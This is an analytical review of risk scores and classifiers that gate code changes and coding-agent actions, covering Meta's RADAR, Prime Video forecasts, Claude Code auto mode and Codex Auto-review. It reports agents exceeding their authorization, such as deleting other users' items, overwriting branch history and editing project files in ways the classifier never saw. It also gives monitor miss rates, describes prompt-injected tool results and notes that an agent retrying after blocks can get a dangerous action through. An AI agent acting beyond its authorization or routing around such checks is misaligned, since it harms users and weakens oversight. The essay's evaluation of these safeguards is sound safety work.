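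Incidents per landed change fell by about two thirds, which is impressive, but there was no control group, and the forecasts probably don't explain the whole drop. In the test on past data, holding back 27.3% of changes caught 60.8% of incidents, so holding back 16% would catch fewer. Even if Meta had prevented every incident it caught, the rate per landed change would have fallen by only a little over half compared with having no freeze, and the previous winter had one. Unless the model in use was much better than the one in the test, something else must have helped, such as better testing or luck.

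By August 2025, Meta had 19 uses for the score. It also reported that during a partner event in 2024, engineers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with little effect on users.

### An extra reviewer for the riskiest changes

A randomised trial gives better evidence of what happens when people act on the score. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly split the riskiest 5% of code changes over five weeks into two groups. The 7,981 changes in the control group went through ordinary review. For the other 7,813, the software added a reviewer and warned a change's author if they tried to merge it without approval from that reviewer or another recommended one. The author could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

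| Outcome | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|
| Final versions that score below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Changes that the author abandons | +13.09% |
| Reviewers' comments | +6.18% |
| Versions of each change | +4.89% |
| Time reviewers spend on the change | +0.97% |
| Time from first version to landing | +0.45% |

These are relative differences. For example, if 40% of final versions in the control group scored below the threshold, about 44% did in the other group. Because the groups were random, we can be fairly confident that the new procedure caused the difference, but we can't tell whether the reviewer or the warning was responsible.

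But a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk. Authors could avoid the warning by getting the score below the threshold, so they had a reason to make a change look safer as well as to make it safer. For example, the test plan is part of the language model's input, so a more reassuring plan might lower the score even if the code stays the same. Authors in the trial also wrote more versions, and each new version was another chance for the score to drop by luck. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that the drop is an output of the model, not an observed reduction in risk.

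A second trial, with 5,372 changes, assigned reviewers who were better suited to each change. They left 9.94% more comments than reviewers chosen by the old method, but the share of final versions below the threshold didn't change significantly. This adds to the doubt that expert attention was the main reason for the lower scores in the first trial, since we might then expect better reviewers to lower them further. However, the second trial could have missed a small effect.

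The actual risk probably fell somewhat in the first trial, since reviewers raised more points and authors abandoned more changes. An abandoned change can't cause an incident unless its author resubmits it in another form.

The trial was too small to measure the effect on incidents. In Abreu and colleagues' data, about 0.9% of the riskiest 5% of changes caused an incident. At that rate, each group would have about 70 incidents, and a difference of less than a third could easily be due to chance. To detect a 10% reduction reliably, Meta would need about 170,000 changes in each group, which would take roughly two years at the trial's pace.

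### RADAR and code without human review

AI agents then made reviewers much scarcer. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and attribute over 80% of the increase to agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which uses the score to remove reviewers from the safest changes instead of adding them to the riskiest.

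An agent's change usually has to get through these stages to land without human review:

1. It comes from an automated source that Meta has approved, and doesn't touch open-source code, code subject to financial reporting law or anything else that requires additional review.
2. Its Diff Risk Score is below the threshold for that source.
3. A language model reads the code and classifies every part as a safe type of change, such as deleting unused code or adding log messages, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk, such as a logic error, sends the change to a person.
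4. It passes a set of fixed automated checks.
5. The software waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject the change.

The default threshold depends on who or what wrote the change.

| Source of the change | Changes whose score is low enough | What the source needs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Safest 5% | A suitable role and a place in an on-call rotation |
| Agent following a runbook | Safest 20% | A good record over the past 60 days |
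| Agent following a trusted runbook | Safest 50% | The same, and a place on Meta's list |
| Other AI tool that rewrites code | Safest 20% | Approval of its configuration |
| Program that follows fixed rules | All (no score needed) | Approval of the program |

A runbook is a standing set of instructions for one kind of job, such as removing dead code. To qualify, it needs 60 days with no incidents, few reverts (landed changes that someone later undoes), few rejections by people and a minimum number of landed changes. Two runbooks that produce identical code can therefore get different treatment if one has a history of reverts. Engineers' changes go through a first step that lets an author land a change before a person reviews it, and a stricter second step that can cancel that later review.

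A runbook does one narrow job repeatedly, so its past results are a better guide to its next change than an engineer's past results are to theirs. This can justify trusting agents with the safest 50% of changes and engineers with only 5%.

An incident-free record is weak evidence that a runbook is safe unless it covers many changes, because incidents are rare. In Abreu and colleagues' data, about one change in 594 caused an incident. A runbook with that average risk would have an 84% chance of landing 100 changes without an incident. Showing with 95% confidence that a runbook was safer than average would take about 1,800 changes without an incident. Reverts and rejections are presumably more common than incidents, so they can reveal a bad runbook sooner. Meta also gives each runbook a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, which limits the harm it can do before anyone notices.

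Each organization within Meta can choose its own thresholds. One has set its threshold for automated changes so loosely that the score hardly matters, and relies instead on the language model that reads the code. RADAR's overall results are therefore not a test of the Diff Risk Score alone.

### Why a fiftieth of the incidents doesn't settle the matter

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, peaking at about 25,000 reviews a day. Its changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and led to incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that changes under human review took several times as long to close.

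The revert and incident rates divide by all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't land. If they count only reverts and incidents from changes that RADAR landed, the incident rate per landed change would be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate would be just over half. These are still good results, especially for incidents.

But RADAR's changes were safer to begin with, because RADAR selects for safety. In Abreu and colleagues' data, the half of changes that the language model rated safest caused 35 incidents and the other half caused 270. Those changes predate RADAR, and human review was the norm for both halves, so selection alone can produce a gap of almost eight to one. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and accepts only simple kinds of change, which should widen the gap.

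The invented example below shows how a fiftieth of the incidents could hide harm from skipping review.

| | Incidents per 100,000 changes with human review | Incidents per 100,000 changes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes selected as safe | 1 | 2 |
| All other changes | 100 | Unknown |

Without human review, the selected changes cause 2 incidents per 100,000, a fiftieth of the rate for the other changes. With review, they would cause 1 per 100,000, so skipping review has doubled their risk. Meta would have to compare these two rates to measure the effect of skipping review, but it can't, because it has no record of the same kinds of change with and without review.

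Mockus and colleagues encountered a similar problem. In their data, changes with more reviewers caused more incidents, probably because engineers asked for more reviewers when a change already looked dangerous. This pattern is poor evidence that Meta should review dangerous code less, and the lower incident rate among RADAR's unreviewed changes is equally poor evidence that review does no good.

The most direct evidence about skipping review is in a footnote. Experts at Meta examined every incident from RADAR's changes and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is reassuring, but the experts already knew what had gone wrong, and Adams and colleagues don't describe how the experts made this judgment. It also doesn't cover reverts or smaller bugs that never became incidents.

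Even so, the low incident rate is a good argument for RADAR, because review can't prevent more incidents than would happen without it. If the incident rate for other changes is still about one in 594, the rate for RADAR's changes is roughly one in 20,000 to 30,000, depending on the denominator. A person would have to read at least that many of its changes, on average, to prevent one incident. Unless incidents are extremely harmful, reviewers could do more good elsewhere, even if skipping review raises the risk slightly. The weak point in this calculation is the one-in-594 rate, which comes from one part of Meta in 2023.

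The evidence about the threshold is weaker. Meta relaxed it from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that this didn't reduce safety, but they give only overall revert and incident rates, not separate figures for before and after. A rise in incidents among the newly eligible changes might not show in the overall rates. They also acknowledge that other rules and models may have changed at the same time.

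Meta could get a better answer by sending a random share of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers. Incidents would be too rare to compare, since even 100,000 changes in each group might produce only three to five. But reverts are probably common enough, and the reviewers' objections would show what RADAR misses. Such a trial would not detect slower effects, such as engineers knowing less about code that nobody has read. Adams and colleagues think this trade-off is favorable for now but may change as RADAR handles more of the code.

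### Prime Video and other companies

Other companies have started to use similar systems. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes an open-source version of RADAR that can approve changes by the maintainers of PyTorch, a machine learning library. *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (Deitke, 2026) reports that a review process with a risk-assessment bot cut the time to merge a change at Duolingo, a language-learning company, from 18 hours to 12 without increasing defects. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes Anthropic's goal as the least human review time that doesn't increase reverts or incidents. That goal is sensible, but a small team could cut review too far and have too few incidents to notice.

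Amazon Prime Video has published a more detailed study of the forecasts themselves, *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, by Kurup, Suh and colleagues. The company freezes all changes around live events such as football matches, although only about 5% of changes lead to an incident report. The researchers tested forecasters on 149 changes that had caused incidents and 2,831 that hadn't. To protect privacy and make the forecasts work for new projects, they used no information about the author or the code's history. Claude Sonnet 3.7 measured features of the code such as its complexity, other software counted breaches of coding style, and a set of decision trees combined the results into a forecast.

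| Forecaster | Harmful changes flagged (of 149) | Harmless changes flagged (of 2,831) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | about 117 | about 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a few examples | about 116 | about 623 |

The language model caught as many harmful changes as the decision trees, but with about 70 times as many false alarms. Newer models may do better. Code complexity was the most useful information. The size of the change added nothing, although it was one of the stronger predictors in Mockus and colleagues' regression.

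Prime Video's decision trees flagged about 4% of changes and caught 79% of the harmful ones, while Meta's language model caught 26% when it flagged 5%. These figures don't show that Amazon has a much better forecaster, because the tests differed. Meta tested its model on changes made after the ones in its training data, as in real use, whereas Kurup and colleagues mixed older and newer Prime Video changes in both training and testing. Their harmful changes also came from the 40 software packages with the most incident-related reviews, which may have made them easier to recognize. Harmful changes were about 30 times as common in their data as in Meta's. If the decision trees kept the same catch rate and false alarm rate but harmful changes were as rare as in Meta's data, about 29% of their flags would be correct, compared with 93% in the study.

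Prime Video hasn't yet used these forecasts to make decisions. Kurup and colleagues plan to run the system in the background during live events and compare its forecasts with what happens. Because nobody will act on the forecasts, they can't alter the outcomes, and the test avoids the missing results that a working trigger causes. But as long as the freeze blocks nearly every change during a match, the test will have few outcomes from the conditions that matter most.

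## What happened when a classifier replaced users' approval prompts?

Meta uses its score to decide who reads finished code, but coding agents also need checks while they work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running most commands or changing files. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, approves or blocks actions instead, and the user gets involved only if it keeps blocking the agent. Auto mode became the default on most plans in August. The classifier judges one action at a time rather than estimating the probability that the whole task will succeed, but its use shows what happens when a model takes over a check that people used to make.

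### How the classifier decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that only read or search files run without review by the classifier. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, because users can inspect and undo them through version control. The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and most other actions.

The classifier's first stage gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block when in doubt. If that answer is to block, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 "overeager" ones, in which an agent had tried to help but gone beyond what its user authorized.

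| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

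The 17% represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could be from 8% to 30%. The 52 include only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so they leave out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. The limit matters because the classifier could miss a dangerous action on any new attempt. If it missed 17% of dangerous actions independently, an agent that tried three would get at least one through 43% of the time.

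False alarms alone should rarely trigger the limit, since at a rate of 0.4% it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 false alarms. But they can cluster. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If the agent reaches the limit with no user present to ask, the current version skips the blocked action and lets the agent continue, whereas the original version ended the run.

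### What the classifier sees

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic withholds the explanations so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It withholds tool results because files and web pages can contain misleading instructions.

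Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. The classifier was worse at judging the overeager actions when it was also given the agent's messages and tool results. It had the fewest misses when it was given only the actions, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The chosen design limits what the classifier can check. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that number or invented it, or whether the job belongs to somebody else. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing information. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software now reports to the classifier whether there is any.

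### Paid testers against the classifier

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how carefully the user would otherwise check the agent's actions. Anthropic says auto mode is an improvement for people who skip permission checks, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully. In August it published evidence that few people review actions that carefully.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because attentive users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every action were safe. But the much higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people give more thought to some decisions than to others.

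A study with 1,053 paid professional testers measured attention directly. The testers did coding work in a test environment. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what, and approving the prompt did no damage. Anthropic's totals imply these results:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
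|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgment to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught just 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so those commands were also harder than average for people to catch.

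Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is better evidence of fatigue than Turan's simulation, which assumed a reviewer who starts out perfect. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

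The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small flaws in the study to explain, but it may be smaller in ordinary work. The testers were not risking their own projects, so real users may be more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier than borderline cases. The comparison also ignores false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false alarm rate comes from an earlier test with different actions.

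### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A grade of 7 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that grade that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

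These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the pipeline flagged each kind. The invented figures below show why this matters.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |

Here auto mode looks much safer among flagged sessions but causes slightly more harm overall. If the pipeline caught all the serious harm, this would happen whenever it flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

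Users also chose their own mode, and some chose manual review because the work was dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action personally when working on production systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed actions just as well as the classifier did. On the other hand, auto mode sessions may run longer and so have more opportunities for harm. The classifier may have a real benefit, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

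A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, so for many users the realistic alternative to the classifier is no checks at all, rather than manual approval. A classifier that catches most dangerous actions is clearly better than no checks.

About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a block, but these blocks could all be false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of containing at least one block. Anthropic presents the figure as evidence that the classifier is useful, but someone would have to check the blocked actions to find out how many were false alarms.

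### Why an independent test found 81% missed

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests with deliberately unclear limits. The requests were to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old branches or stored files. Each environment also contained similar items that the agent wasn't supposed to touch, such as another user's jobs.

The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 went beyond its authorization. Auto mode let 115 of those through, or 81%. Of these, 51 were never sent to the classifier because they were edits inside the project folder. For example, when the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, the agent removed entries from the project file that listed them. In an ordinary project the user could undo such an edit, but here it represented a change to a live system.

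The classifier missed 64 (70%) of the 91 unauthorized actions that reached it. It blocked the other 30%, but it also blocked 32% of the authorized actions it checked, so a block on these requests was no evidence that the agent had overstepped. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%, or four more tasks out of 128.

The published miss rates differ so much mainly because the tests contained different kinds of danger.

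| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 from employees' real sessions, which somebody had noticed | 17% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 prompts showing clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 that affected the wrong items after an unclear request | 81% |
| Same, only actions the classifier saw | 91 | 70% |

The miss rate in ordinary use depends on how often each kind of danger comes up, so none of these figures measures it. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions after clear requests and 70% after unclear ones, and both kinds of action are equally common, it misses 44% overall. Ji and colleagues also caution that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

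### Rules that nobody had stated

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, investigated why the unclear requests were so hard. They reran the 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The three agents proposed 143 unauthorized actions, and 132 of these broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request hadn't mentioned ownership.

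A classifier cannot apply a rule it has no information about, so the researchers added one sentence to each request to state the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete. They then had the classifiers evaluate the same actions again.

| | Unauthorized actions missed, before → after | Authorized actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
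| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The table can't be used to rank the products, because each classifier judged its own agent's actions. Some of the samples are also small. Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 unauthorized actions, and the classifier missed 13 of them in the live runs, but 10 and 16 when the researchers repeated the test. So it isn't clear that the newer version is better than the earlier one, which missed 70%.

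Stronger classifiers didn't solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with a stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the second-stage questions and the software treats a refusal as a block. Its false alarms on a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When the researchers reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorized action in 384 runs. An operator may therefore gain more from a clearer request than from a better classifier. But the researchers took these sentences from the answer key. A real user may not think of every limit in advance, and an incomplete statement would probably help less.

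Agents don't reliably stop to ask when a request leaves its limits unstated. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents unclear requests with no approval step, and the agents overstepped in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. The agents were hardly less likely to go ahead when given hints that a mistake could affect a shared or production system.

It's also unknown whether users would catch these actions themselves. They know which files are theirs, information the classifier often lacks, but they would have to read the prompt closely. That is doubtful, since the testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

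A clear request isn't always enough either, because a command can do more than its name suggests. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed it, and the tool also overwrote the project's source code. The paper's alternative first runs the command in an isolated copy and shows the approving model what changed. With that information, the model blocked the command, and the agent then copied the files safely by itself. The isolated run added about half a second to each approved command.

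### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. When Codex needs approval to act outside those limits, a separate agent reviews the request in place of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

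OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, shows that the reviewer sees more than Anthropic's classifier does.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Reading, and edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox allows |
| Agent's visible messages | Withheld | Shown |
| Tool results | Withheld | Shown, in shortened form |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Withheld | Withheld |
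| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that showing the reviewer tool results helps when requests state the limits. They had nine models judge the same actions under one procedure. With the original requests, misses went from 58% to 62% when tool results were added. Once the requests stated the limits, adding tool results cut misses from 9% to 2%. The largest gain was on commands that canceled a job by its number, because only the tool results showed whose job it was. However, tool results can also contain text that could mislead the reviewer.

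Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behavior. Anthropic's 83% came from real cases, so the two figures don't show which system is better. The 99% approval rate is also an uncertain measure of false alarms, because OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, and users approve some requests they shouldn't.

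Some of the unauthorized actions that Auto-review let through in Yang and colleagues' test reflect a policy choice rather than a mistake. Auto-review rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 unauthorized actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the action seemed limited or reversible. An operator who cares mainly about irreversible damage might accept that, but one who wants the agent to stay strictly within its instructions would not.

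The only direct comparison of the two products, commissioned by Anthropic, measured how well the agents resisted hostile instructions in content they read. All 720 attempts failed against each of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even with permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the difference comes mostly from the agents rather than the systems that check them. OpenAI had released a newer Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

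### Products that forecast whole tasks

Neither system estimates whether the agent will finish its job. Other products come closer to using such a forecast to decide who does the work. A model router chooses between a cheap and an expensive model for each request. Some coding agents can attach a confidence rating to a task, and a customer-service bot can pass a conversation to a person when the bot is unlikely to resolve the problem.

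The decision to use an expensive model, like the decision to call in an engineer, should depend on how much it would help. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.10 and has a 70% chance of success, while an expensive one costs $1 and has an 85% chance. The expensive model is worth using only if a failure costs more than $0.90/0.15, or $6.

Companies seem to publish almost no outcome data on such forecasts. A useful report would give the success rate at each confidence level and use a random holdout to show how many handovers were necessary. Customer-service figures are also hard to interpret, since a conversation may end without a handover only because the customer gave up. The Google team, unusually, reported both how much forecasts improved the success rate in its bug-repair test and how many fixable bugs were screened out.

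Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a prototype that did bring in people. According to Vorwerck, a small model approved about 90% of an agent's actions and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack. The engineer shelved the prototype when auto mode appeared. Vorwerck gives no figures on how often those people disagreed with the agent.

Anthropic's published results from everyday use mostly measure activity. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and auto mode users at companies submit about 25% more code changes. Those users may have been more productive to begin with, and the figures don't measure the quality of the extra changes.
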